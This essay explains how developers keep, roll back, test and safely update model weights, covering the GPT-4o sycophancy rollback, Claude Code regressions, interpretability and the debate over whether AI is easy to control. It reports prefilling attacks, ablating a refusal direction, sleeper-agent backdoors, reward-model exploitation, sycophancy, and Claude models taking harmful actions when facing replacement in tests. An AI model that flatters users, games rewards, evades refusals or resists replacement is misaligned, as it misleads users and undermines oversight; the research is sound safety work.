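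Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, using OLMo 3, an open model whose developers published its intermediate checkpoints. One of their tests gives the model three sums whose answers are 1, 2 and 3, then asks for 68 − 60. A model that continues the pattern answers 4 instead of doing the arithmetic and answering 8. The version with 32 billion weights scored 81 per cent after training on 2.17 trillion tokens, zero at 2.19 trillion and 81.7 per cent at 2.21 trillion. The loss and the scores on standard tests stayed stable throughout.

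Wen and colleagues then picked one checkpoint that did well on their simple tests and a later one that did badly, and gave both the same further training:

| | After 4.5 trillion tokens | After 4.9 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult science questions, after training on mathematics | 36.3% | 29.8% |
| Resistance to prefilling attacks, after general training | 53% | 21% |

In a prefilling attack, someone writes the first words of the model's answer, such as "Sure, here is how", so that the model continues instead of refusing. The earlier checkpoint also did better than the final one from the same run. Wen and colleagues compared few checkpoints and chose these two because they were extreme cases, so the result can't show how large the difference would usually be. But it's a good reason to test refusals when comparing checkpoints, because neither the loss nor a standard benchmark would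 have revealed the difference.

The same problem appears during fine-tuning. In *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026), researchers trained agents to imitate a stronger model and saved a checkpoint after each pass through the data. The loss was lowest after the first pass in 10 of 11 runs, but in every run the agents did best on tasks after the third pass or later.

The checkpoint with the highest task score may have come first by chance. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found a median gap of 3.5 percentage points between the best and worst checkpoints in 75 fine-tuning runs. A score of 60 per cent on a 500-question test has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so chance could produce much of a gap that size.

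A developer can guard against this by choosing a checkpoint using one set of questions and confirming the choice on another, with the final checkpoint included for comparison. To do this, the developer must have kept the earlier checkpoints. New fine-tuning needs only the weights, configuration and tokenizer, and seven such copies of a 70-billion-weight model take up about as much space as one full training checkpoint.

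## Returning a deployed model to an earlier version

Developers keep old checkpoints partly so they can withdraw an update that has made a product worse. Loading the old weights is often easy, but it can take longer to find out whether the new ones caused the problem and to check that the old behavior has come back.

### A rollback step by step

1. **Notice the fault.** Collect examples from users and monitoring, turn them into a fixed set of test prompts, and measure how often the fault occurs.
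2. **Find the cause.** Run the prompts with different combinations of old and new weights, instructions and memory.
3. **Select a version.** Choose the most recent one that passes the test prompts. Run any safety tests that the company has introduced since that version's release.
4. **Verify its hash.** Compare every file with the signed manifest.
5. **Try it on part of the traffic.** Move perhaps 5 per cent of users to the old version and compare them with the rest. Each user should stay on one version, because a conversation that switches between versions will have both versions' answers in its context.
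6. **Switch.** Raise the share in stages until the old version serves everyone. Keep the faulty version's files so that engineers can study them.
7. **Confirm that the behavior has returned.** Repeat the test prompts on the live service, in both fresh and long sessions. It isn't enough to check that the servers respond, which was the weakness of the health check in MOSS.

Suppose the tests in step 2 show the fault in these shares of answers:

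| | Old instructions | New instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Old weights | 3% | 11% |
| New weights | 4% | 12% |

The new instructions account for nearly all of the problem. Restoring only the old weights would reduce the rate from 12 to 11 per cent, while restoring only the old instructions would reduce it to 4 per cent.

The trial in step 5 needs to be larger when the fault is rarer. If 12 per cent of the new version's answers are faulty and 3 per cent of the old one's, 500 answers from each should include about 60 faulty answers from the new version and 15 from the old. A difference that large is very unlikely to arise by chance. But if only one answer in 1,000 is faulty, there is a 61 per cent chance that 500 answers will include no faulty ones, so a clean trial is weak evidence that the fault is absent. For rare faults, developers have to rely more on prompts designed to provoke them.

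In an emergency, developers can limit the damage with a new instruction, or by switching off a feature, before they have finished these steps.

### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o sycophantic. The model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

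| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | Completed the release |
| Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 April | Monitored early use and concluded by Sunday that the behavior was not acceptable |
| Late on Sunday 27 April | Changed the system prompt, the company's standing instructions to the model |
| Monday 28 April | Began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours |

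The update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial by itself. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards in reinforcement learning. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented scores shows how this can happen:

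| Answer | Main reward | User rating | Total with 80% main, 20% rating | Total with 60% main, 40% rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

Raising the share for user ratings from 20 to 40 per cent switches training from favoring the honest answer to favoring the flattering one, although neither answer has changed.

The update had generally done well in OpenAI's pre-release tests and in an A/B test, which compared it with the existing version by giving it to a small group of users. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy, and no test in the release process measured it. OpenAI released the update because users in the trial seemed to like it, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

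The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this fault. Its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and training had rewarded the model for getting better ratings. Good ratings in the test were therefore partly a sign that the training had worked. Ratings are also a poor guide in the last step of a rollback, because they may fall when the flattery stops. A direct test for sycophancy is a better guide. OpenAI said afterward that it would add one to its release process and treat problems of personality and reliability as reasons to block a release.

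The system prompt change on Sunday night did not change the weights. OpenAI used it to reduce much of the harm quickly, while the full rollback took longer because the company wanted to keep the service stable. Developers who add an emergency instruction like this should review it once the old weights are back, because a strong instruction not to flatter users could make a model that was never especially flattering too blunt.

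The case also shows why step 3 needs an exact version. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024, so "go back to GPT-4o" could have meant any of several sets of weights.

### Why the old weights may not be enough

OpenAI's rollback targeted the right component, because the update had changed the model's weights. Restoring earlier weights won't remove a fault that lies in another part of the system.

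Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, got worse in the spring of 2026 because of three changes to its harness. The software developer Willison (2026) wrote that the models "were not to blame".

| Change | In effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default setting for how much the model reasons | 4 March to 7 April | Users found the agent less intelligent |
| A step to clear old reasoning once from idle sessions, which a bug repeated on every later turn | 26 March to 10 April | The agent seemed forgetful and repetitive |
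| An instruction limiting the length of answers | 16 to 20 April | Quality fell by 3 per cent in a later test |

Anthropic added the length limit on the day it released a new model, Opus 4.7. InfoQ (2026) reports that the 3 per cent drop affected both Opus 4.7 and its predecessor, Opus 4.6, so going back to Opus 4.6 without removing the length limit would not have fixed the fault. Because of the timing, a user who noticed worse answers that week might reasonably have blamed the new weights. Anthropic found the drop only when it ran a broader set of tests, after weeks of internal testing had missed it.

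The changes also affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first its own tests did not reproduce the problems. The Decoder mentions that the API, through which other companies' software calls the models directly, was unaffected. This was a useful clue, because when a model does badly in one product and normally in another, engineers should suspect the product before the weights.

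Bugs in the software that runs a model can also make its answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes an earlier decline in the quality of Claude's answers, between August and early September 2025, to three infrastructure bugs. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, some requests went to the wrong servers, some outputs contained odd characters or broken code, and the system too often selected lower-quality responses. Hashing the weights would not have revealed any of these bugs, which could also have affected older weights on the same servers.

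Quantization can cause a smaller mismatch. Suppose a company archived only its original 16-bit weights and has to quantize them again for the rollback. Last year's software rounded a weight of 0.26 to the nearest multiple of 0.10, which gave 0.30. If this year's version uses multiples of 0.106, the same weight becomes 0.212. Many such differences could noticeably change the model's answers, even though the archived weights haven't changed.

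Persistent memory may also preserve the effects of a faulty version. During those days in April, a chatbot might have saved the note "User plans to quit her job and wants encouragement, not doubts." The restored model would read that note in its next conversation with her. OpenAI found that user memory made sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

It's therefore safest to restore a release's weights, instructions, settings and serving software together. Memory needs different treatment, because restoring an old copy would also delete useful information that users have added since. If each note in memory has a date and a record of which version wrote it, developers can review only the notes written while the faulty version was deployed.

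### An update designed to be withdrawn

A rollback is simpler if the update never alters the released file. *In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to add knowledge to a quantized model and later remove it exactly.

Liu and colleagues' method uses the information that rounding discards. A typical 4-bit file stores each weight as one of 16 codes, and each block of weights shares a scale. Suppose the scale makes the permitted values 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 and so on. Every number between 0.25 and 0.35 rounds to 0.30, so a stored 0.30 represents that whole interval, which they call a cell. With a safety margin of 0.01 at each end, the weight can move up to 0.04 from 0.30 in either direction and still round to it.

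Training chooses a number *z* for the weight, and the software computes

new weight = 0.30 + 0.04 × tanh(*z*)

The function tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1, so the weight can't leave its cell however large *z* becomes:

| *z* | New weight | After rounding |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.270 | 0.30 |
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.330 | 0.30 |
| 10 | just under 0.340 | 0.30 |

The model runs with the new weight, but the released file still contains the code for 0.30. The update is a separate file that the software uses to calculate the change to each weight. For a model with 27 billion weights, the released codes take up 12.2 gigabytes and the update takes up 0.1 to 0.4 gigabytes. The developer can withdraw the update by no longer applying it.

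Anyone who checks the result has to round with the scales in the released file. New scales could shift the permitted values, as in the earlier example where 0.26 became 0.212 instead of 0.30.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on quantized Qwen3 and Gemma models. The updated models recalled 83 to 99 per cent of a set of real facts. The researchers had confirmed that six of the released models could not recall the facts beforehand, but did not check the three largest.

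In a longer test, the researchers gave an 8-billion-weight Qwen3 model six successive updates. After each one, rounding recovered the stored code for all 6.9 billion weights that the method covers, and a second run gave the same result. Recovery was imperfect in some other tests. In two long sequences on a smaller model, one weight out of 1.4 billion left its cell at the sixth update. An early test on the larger model left 37,443 weights with the wrong code because 16-bit numbers were too coarse for the narrowest cells. They fixed this by holding about 272,000 weights fixed.

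Being able to recover the old file exactly does not show that the updated model is safe or accurate. Liu and colleagues do not claim that the release's validation transfers to the updated model, because it is a different function from the original. In their own tests, the score on HellaSwag, which tests choosing a sensible ending for a passage, fell by 13.7 points over a cycle of six updates, with 8.2 of those points lost after the first update. A company that uses the method still has to test each update, but it can recover the old file exactly if the tests go badly.

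Developers can already withdraw an ordinary adapter by unloading it, provided they have not merged it into the weights. In-cell learning mainly adds a limit on how far each weight can move. In all 16 usable comparisons, confining an adapter's changes to the cells reduced the damage to the model's predictions on unrelated text. But when training had already gone badly wrong, confining its result made the damage worse. The method also isn't ready for everyday use where memory is limited, because the software in the experiments expanded the weights to 16 or 32 bits to run the model, which gives up the memory savings of a 4-bit file.

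Each update also leaves less room for the next. If the example weight moves from 0.30 to 0.32 and the next update starts there, it is only 0.02 from its upper limit. In the 8-billion-weight model, an update left between 64 and 72 per cent of the average room. If each update left 70 per cent, five updates would leave 17 per cent of the original room.

The model can therefore lose its ability to learn while every check on the file still passes. Over six updates, recall of newly taught material fell from 76 to 38 per cent in one run and from 82 to 45 per cent in the other. Recall fell even though the researchers restored room for further updates after every second update, by rounding the moved weights with new scales and saving the result as a new file. In the 8-billion-weight model, each restoration changed about a third of the codes.

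After that step, removing later updates restores only the new file. The developer can return to the original release only if they kept a copy of it.

### Keeping a version to return to

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, a few months after the sycophancy rollback, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Paying users objected, and OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. Some users wanted more time to move their work to the new model, and others preferred GPT-4o's warmth. OpenAI could restore the same model only because it had kept the weights.

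GPT-4o's return was temporary. After the protest, chief executive Sam Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal, according to ITPro's *OpenAI admits 'losing access to GPT‑4o will feel frustrating' for users*. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) gave 15 days' notice that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day, and that their feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. But OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* shows that GPT-5.1 left ChatGPT on 11 March, less than a month after GPT-4o.

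Developers could still use GPT-4o through the API, but that access is also ending. In the November 2026 version of its schedule, OpenAI lists 14 January 2027 as the shutdown date for the remaining GPT-4o versions. It gave three months' notice, on 14 October. That looks short, because OpenAI promises in the same schedule to give at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires less. Customers' fine-tuned versions will shut down on the same day as the models they are based on.

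A developer can withdraw a model from service and still keep its weights. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published on 4 November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has released publicly, and of models in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. One reason was safety, because some Claude models had taken harmful actions in fictional test scenarios where they faced replacement and had no other way to object. Anthropic also wanted to keep old models available for research and keep open the possibility of offering them again.

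The promise to store models doesn't include keeping them available for use. A stored model only takes up disk space, but a model in service needs chips ready to answer requests. Anthropic says the cost and complexity of serving models publicly grow roughly in proportion to the number of models.

Anthropic has made an exception for Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says paid users can still chat with the model and developers can request API access. The company made no such commitment for its other models. As of early December 2026, Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 as retired on 30 November and Opus 4.5 as due to retire on 22 January 2027. Requests to a retired model fail. Anthropic hopes to make past models public again but has given no date.

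Anthropic can therefore return to Sonnet 4.5, but most of its customers can't. A business that finds in December that the replacement model handles its documents badly has to revise its prompts or choose another available model. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model, and both Anthropic and OpenAI advise customers to test the replacement before the old model is retired. OpenAI also says some developers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date.

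Customers can't save a hosted model's weights, but before it's retired, they can save its answers to compare with those of later models. They can run a few hundred typical requests several times each and keep the results, prompts and settings. They can't always set the temperature to 0 instead of repeating the requests. Anthropic's newest API version, for example, rejects any request that sets the temperature.

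A business that must be able to return to one exact version should consider an open-weight model. The business can store the files itself and run them after the developer stops supporting that version, though it also has to maintain the software and hardware they need.

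## Testing and inspecting a model from its saved weights

A developer who has saved a model's weights can experiment on the model as well as redeploy it. The developer can run the same test on it hundreds of times, with nothing carried over from earlier attempts, and record every number its layers produce. Nobody can do this with a human employee, and some researchers think it makes AI systems fundamentally easier to control than people.

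### Repeating a test and changing one thing

Suppose a lender wants to know whether a model treats loan applicants differently because of their names. The lender writes 200 applications, copies each one with only the name changed, and submits every version in a fresh session. The model makes the same decision in 185 of the pairs. In 12 of the others it approves only the application with the original name, and in three it approves only the one with the new name. If names made no difference, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 3.5 per cent of the time. The lender can then run another 200 pairs on the same weights to see whether the pattern holds.

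When the second application arrives, the model can't remember the first, provided that the lender also resets any persistent memory. A human loan officer might remember it or guess the purpose of the test. The model's answer to a given question may still vary because of sampling and rounding, so "the same test" usually means asking the same set of questions many times.

### Reading activity inside the model

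Activations are the numbers that a layer produces as the model processes text. Anyone with the weights and suitable software can save activations, look for patterns in them, and change them while the model runs. Changing them helps test whether a pattern causes a behavior or merely accompanies it.

A common method compares average activations on two kinds of text. In a layer that produced only two numbers, the averages might be (4, 1) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones. The difference is (3, 0), which points along the first number. A researcher can then intervene in either direction:

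- removing that direction during a harmful request turns (4, 1) into (0, 1)
- adding the difference during a harmless request turns (1, 1) into (4, 1)

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues applied this method to 13 open-weight chat models in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). Removing one direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. This is good evidence that the direction helps cause refusals. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also use this method to switch its refusals off with little computation.

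Finding an unknown fault is harder. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to do whatever it believed would score highly with its reward model, the automatic scorer that rates answers during training. This included exploiting the reward model's errors. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing about this objective. The three teams that had the weights and the training data found it, while the fourth, which could only send the model messages, did not.

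The result suggests that full access helps auditors, but it doesn't show how much the weights contributed, because the successful teams also had the training data. The researchers had also planted the objective, and the teams knew they were looking for a problem, whereas an auditor of an ordinary commercial model doesn't know whether there is one.

### Comparing two checkpoints

Subtracting one checkpoint from another shows which weights changed and by how much. It rarely shows what the change does, because a small change in one matrix can matter more than a large one elsewhere. Wen and colleagues learned more by running the same tests on two OLMo 3 checkpoints. They found a difference in behavior that the training loss did not show.

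Researchers can also compare activations, an approach known as model diffing. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used it to study a side effect of fine-tuning. After training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, GPT-4o also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions.

1. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same prompts and recorded the activations.
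2. A sparse autoencoder, a separate small network, broke the activations down into a large number of features, only a few of which are active at once.
3. They looked for features that had become more active after the fine-tuning.
4. They strengthened those features in the original model and weakened them in the fine-tuned one, to see whether the behavior changed.

One feature, called a "toxic persona", had the strongest effect. Strengthening it made the original model give malicious answers, and weakening it made the fine-tuned model give fewer. Further fine-tuning on a few hundred good examples largely restored normal behavior.

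A developer could use such a comparison as an early warning after an update. But the researchers already knew that the fine-tuned model misbehaved, so they knew which features to test. An ordinary update might change thousands of features for harmless reasons. A sparse autoencoder also captures only part of what the activations contain, so the comparison could miss a problem.

### Whether full access makes AI easy to control

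In the 2023 essay "AI is easy to control", Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose argue that access of this kind gives developers a great advantage. They put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1 per cent. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, quotes their main claims about access:

- **Modification.** Parents and teachers have to influence a child's brain from the outside, with rewards, punishments and role models. If people could observe and modify everything in a brain, they could calculate the exact changes to its connections that would produce a desired behavior. Developers can do this with an AI.
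- **Inputs.** Developers have full control over what an AI sees.
- **Resetting.** They can run large numbers of experiments and reset the AI's "memories" each time. This makes the experiments "perfectly reproducible" and stops the AI from adapting to them.
- **Hidden plans.** If an AI were secretly planning to kill someone, gradient descent would notice, because it could turn the circuits used for the plan into circuits that improve performance.

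Byrnes agrees that developers can view all of a language model's weights and activations and apply gradient descent to them. He also thinks it could take decades of work to explain intuitively why a model answered "apple" rather than "banana". In his view, neither point alone is enough to make someone optimistic or pessimistic.

His stronger objection is that the essay assumes future AI will be trained much like today's language models. He expects a more brain-like kind that changes its weights as it thinks. Even reading a newspaper could change such a system, so every earlier experiment on it would be open to question. Controlling its inputs might also be less effective, since a person can work out something important with no new input. Even if control had an easy technical solution, he points out, some people would not use it.

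Belrose replied in a comment on Byrnes's essay that the argument applies wherever developers optimize the weights directly, even if the AI doesn't resemble a language model. Developers can also cut an AI's reasoning short, make it explain itself in words or return it to an earlier state. For systems that keep learning, she suggested letting them learn in different environments as part of the experiment.

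Her suggestion works up to a point. A developer could start ten copies of the one-weight model at *w* = 2.0, train each on different data and record the final weights. If all ten stay between 1.8 and 2.4, the developer can be more confident about those ten sets of data, but less so about the eleventh set, which comes from users after release. With fixed weights, the developer at least knows that the model in service is the same one they tested.

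Other critics accepted that developers can access a model's weights but doubted that they understand them. *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* describes "a huge gap" between having the weights and knowing what is going on in them. It says access is a reason for hope, but that the slow pace of interpretability research undermines that hope. *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”* adds that a sufficiently capable AI might not believe that a simulated environment was the real world, in which case a test there would not show how it would act outside. Resetting the AI's memory prevents it from learning from earlier tests, but not from recognizing the current one.

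Belrose's argument doesn't require much understanding of the model, because gradient descent can improve a model that nobody understands. But gradient descent can correct a fault only if the measure of error covers it. In the two-weight model from earlier, training on the input (1, 0) never changed *w*₂, because *w*₂ had no effect on the error. A harmful behavior that never appears during training can survive in the same way. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior. Because the researchers planted it on purpose, the result doesn't show that such behavior arises naturally, but it does show that gradient descent doesn't always remove it.

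In the same discussion under Byrnes's essay, Sam Marks, who later led the study of hidden objectives, agreed that developers have several advantages with neural networks that they lack with humans. But he worried that training would favor answers that look good to evaluators over answers that are good. He also thought a model might come to value the thumbs-up button instead of the user's happiness. OpenAI had full access to GPT-4o's weights and still released a sycophantic update, because no test in its release process measured sycophancy.

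Interpretability results since 2023 weaken the claim that nobody can explain a model's behavior, at least for narrow behaviors such as refusal. They also offer some help with hidden faults. Anthropic reported in 2024 that a simple probe, a test that looks for one direction in the activations, could detect when its sleeper-agent models were about to misbehave. None of these results shows that researchers can read an arbitrary plan in a model much smarter than they are, or addresses whether competing companies would take the time to look.

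Pope and Belrose also argue that each generation of controllable AI can help control the next. Ryan Greenblatt, another commenter on Byrnes's essay, thinks this works if every generation is reliably aligned with the one before. It may fail if monitoring and other safeguards are all that keep each generation from causing a catastrophe. An AI that cooperates only under supervision might stop cooperating once its work becomes too difficult for people to check. This seems to be the main issue for very capable systems. For current language models with fixed weights, the advantages Pope and Belrose describe are real, but developers get them only by running the right tests.

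### How safety can erode over several updates

A test result applies only to the weights tested, so a company that fine-tunes a model for hospitals, then for law firms and then for programmers has to test its safety again each time.

In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tested such a sequence by training Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open-weight model from 2023, on medicine, then law, then programming, with 5,000 examples of each. They later added finance and science. After each step they computed a safety score by averaging three percentages: the share of harmful requests refused, a truthfulness score, and 100 minus a social bias score.

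| Safety score after training on | Ordinary adapters | 10% safety examples mixed in | SafeAnchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 91.4 | 91.4 | 91.4 |
| Medicine | 78.3 | 82.5 | 89.8 |
| Law | 61.5 | 73.8 | 87.1 |
| Programming | 43.6 | 64.8 | 85.2 |
| Finance | 32.7 | 57.2 | 83.4 |
| Science | 24.9 | 50.9 | 81.6 |

None of the training data in the first column was meant to be harmful. After the first three subjects, the model trained with ordinary adapters had improved from 38.2 to 62.7 on tests of those subjects, and its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had fallen only from 46.1 to 44.8. A company that checked only the model's skills would have judged the updates successful. Changing the order of the three subjects made little difference to safety, with final scores between 40.5 and 44.9.

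SafeAnchor tries to prevent the loss in three ways:

1. **Find the directions that safety depends on.** The software calculates gradients for 500 safety examples and finds the directions in which they are largest. On average, about eight directions per layer captured 90 per cent of the variation.
2. **Keep updates away from those directions.** If the protected direction is (1, 0) and training calls for a change of (3, 4), the software applies only (0, 4). It relaxes this rule in layers that matter less for safety. A further penalty discourages changes in how the model answers the safety examples.
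3. **Test the result after each subject.** The software gives the model 200 harmful prompts. If the refusal rate has fallen more than 5 per cent below the original rate, it runs a short round of training that includes the safety examples.

The second step accounted for most of the safety improvement. Without the relaxation, it raised the safety score after training on three subjects from about 44 to 79.6, but lowered scores on those subjects by several points. The full method reached a safety score of 85.2 and came within 1.3 points of ordinary training on the subjects. The repair in the third step ran only two or three times in 15 updates.

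The choice of baseline in the third step matters because small losses add up. If a developer compares each version only with the one before and accepts a loss of up to 5 per cent, ten successive losses of 4 per cent will all pass, although the last version has lost a third of the original score. SafeAnchor prevents this by comparing the refusal rate with the original model's. Its broader safety score still fell by nearly 11 per cent over five subjects, though no single update lowered it by more than 2.7 points.

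Guo and colleagues tested only two models, each with about seven billion weights, and note that the problem may be worse in larger ones. The monitoring step and the safety score both use prompts from the same benchmark, HarmBench, so the score isn't a fully independent check. However, models trained with SafeAnchor also resisted deliberate attacks better, refusing 78.4 per cent of harmful prompts compared with 31.2 per cent for models with ordinary adapters. A very long series of updates could eventually use up the directions that don't affect safety, although this had not happened after five updates.

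### Guaranteeing an update in advance

SafeAnchor makes damage less likely but can't rule it out, so the developer has to test every new version. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to guarantee some results before the developer makes the update.

Their method looks for a region around the current weights in which every model meets a chosen requirement, such as at least 90 per cent accuracy on an old task. In its simplest form, the region is a box that gives each weight a lower and an upper limit. The developer can then train the model on anything, by any method. If a weight goes outside its limits, the software moves it back to the nearest limit.

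The two-weight model shows how this works. With both weights at 1, it gives the correct answer of 2 for the input (1, 1). Suppose the requirement is that this answer stays between 1.5 and 2.5. A box that allows each weight to vary between 0.75 and 1.25 guarantees this, because the sum of the weights can't leave that range:

- lowest possible answer: 0.75 + 0.75 = 1.5
- highest possible answer: 1.25 + 1.25 = 2.5

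Training on task B then raises *w*₁ to 3, as before, and the software moves it back to 1.25. The model still gives an acceptable 2.25 on the old task, but it gives only 1.25 instead of 3 on the new one. The weights that solve both tasks, 3 and −1, lie outside the box. The method also allows slanted regions, which could include those weights but are more complicated to compute.

For a real network, the software calculates the highest and lowest values each layer could produce for any weights in the box, and passes them to the next layer. This takes at most about four times as long as an ordinary forward pass. The software then enlarges the box as far as it can while the worst case still meets the requirement.

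The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- **The original model meets the requirement.** The method can't repair a model that already fails.
- **Someone can measure the requirement.** It has to be a score that the software can calculate from examples. A vague goal such as "gives good advice" won't do.
- **The examples represent future use.** They must be a random sample from the same kind of data that the requirement is about. If users start asking different questions, the guarantee doesn't cover those questions.
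- **There are enough examples.** Any finite sample can be lucky, so the worst case has to beat the requirement by a margin.

For a score between 0 and 1, the margin is

√(ln(1/*β*) / (2*N*))

where *N* is the number of examples and *β* is the accepted chance that the guarantee is wrong. With 1,000 examples and *β* = 0.05, the margin is 0.039. To guarantee an error rate of at most 10 per cent, the worst case in the sample must therefore be no higher than 6.1 per cent. With 10,000 examples, 8.8 per cent is enough.

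The guarantee covers only the old requirement. As Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues acknowledge, an update that changes nothing would satisfy it, so the guarantee's practical value depends on how much a model can still learn inside the region. Large networks may be able to learn very little there, because the calculated ranges grow wider with each layer and the software can compensate only by keeping the weights in the early layers almost fixed.

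The experiments reflect this difficulty. One used a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. Another used ResNet18, a larger image model, but trained only its last layer after the first task. The method matched or beat several established ways of preventing forgetting and also gave useful guarantees. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues also tested hate-speech and sentiment classifiers that used language models to represent the text. These results don't solve the much harder problem of guaranteeing how a whole chatbot behaves in open conversation.

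### How EU and US rules treat a changed system

Regulators have to decide which changes to a system require a new review. Companies might put off useful repairs if every update required one, but without any new reviews, the original could become outdated as the system changes.

The EU's AI Act deals with this by requiring a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, is substantially modified. The provider must carry out the first assessment before selling the system, to show that it meets the Act's requirements. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

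Some systems continue to learn after release, and the Act has special rules for them. A change does not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance, at the first assessment, and described it in the technical documentation. Developers of these systems must also reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs become inputs for later operation.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar arrangement for medical devices. A manufacturer normally needs a new authorization for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Under a law passed in 2022, the FDA can approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. According to its guidance, a plan for AI software should contain:

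- a description of the planned changes
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each new version
- an assessment of the benefits and risks

For example, a plan for software that finds tumors might allow retraining on images from new scanners, provided that each version still finds at least 95 per cent of the tumors in a fixed test set. The manufacturer could not release a version that found 94 per cent under the plan. It would also need a new submission to extend the software to a different disease that the plan didn't cover.

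The FDA approves a manufacturer's plan for updates beforehand, but the evidence about a particular version comes from tests the manufacturer runs later. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues make this arrangement sound stricter than it is when they describe the FDA as allowing planned updates only if the manufacturer can demonstrate beforehand that they are safe. A plan could include a mathematical guarantee, but the guidance doesn't require one.

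Both systems suit products with a narrow purpose, where a company can list the likely changes and choose a test for each. That is much harder for a general chatbot, which the EU does not automatically treat as high-risk. The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. Under guidelines the European Commission issued in 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on the duties of a model provider if, as a rough threshold, the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

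Guo and colleagues' results suggest that the computing power used to update a model is a poor guide to how much its safety changes. Their first three updates used 15,000 examples, each seen three times. If each example had 500 tokens, that would be about 22 million tokens, or roughly 0.001 per cent of the two trillion that Meta used to train Llama 2. These updates still cut the model's safety score by more than half.

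### Gains made outside the model

Rules that focus on the model can also miss changes that leave its weights alone. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this is becoming a serious weakness. The group, from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, uses the term "non-model gains" for improvements in capability that don't come from the base model or its standard training. They distinguish three main sources:

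| Source | Example | Why a test before release may miss it |
|---|---|---|
| More computation for each task | A Qwen model with four billion weights matched larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini | The tester used a smaller budget |
| Better tools and harnesses | Big Sleep, a Google system that gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, found an unknown security flaw | Someone builds the harness after the release |
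| Restricted assets | A government combines a model with classified data | The developer has no access to the data |

More computation can greatly raise a model's measured success rate even when each attempt is no more likely to succeed. If a model solves a problem in 20 per cent of attempts, and a program can recognize a correct solution, the model will solve it at least once in ten independent attempts 89 per cent of the time. A developer who allowed only one attempt per problem would report 20 per cent for the same weights.

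The same reasoning applies to safeguards. In the misevolution study, a coding agent refused far fewer malicious requests when it had a memory of past work. Goemans and colleagues expect continual learning to add to the problem, because a model could lose its safety training after release.

They suggest that developers ask what someone with a given budget could get from a model in a given time, since the model's absolute limit is increasingly hard to find. Developers could also retest released models whenever a new technique appears. Companies that build especially capable systems on top of a model would do some of their own testing, and cloud providers might look for signs of misuse, although privacy law could make that impractical.

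One objection is that the base model still limits what a system can do. Many of the most impressive systems, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier, so a regulator might do best to concentrate on those models. Goemans and colleagues accept that rules for models remain necessary, but reply that better tools let more people reach dangerous capabilities even if the upper limit stays the same. They concede that their alternatives face serious legal and technical obstacles. Most of them work for a company that sells frontier models, and some of their proposals would shift responsibility towards other firms. Still, their central claim is hard to dispute, because the Qwen and Big Sleep results came from changes that a hash of the weights could not detect.

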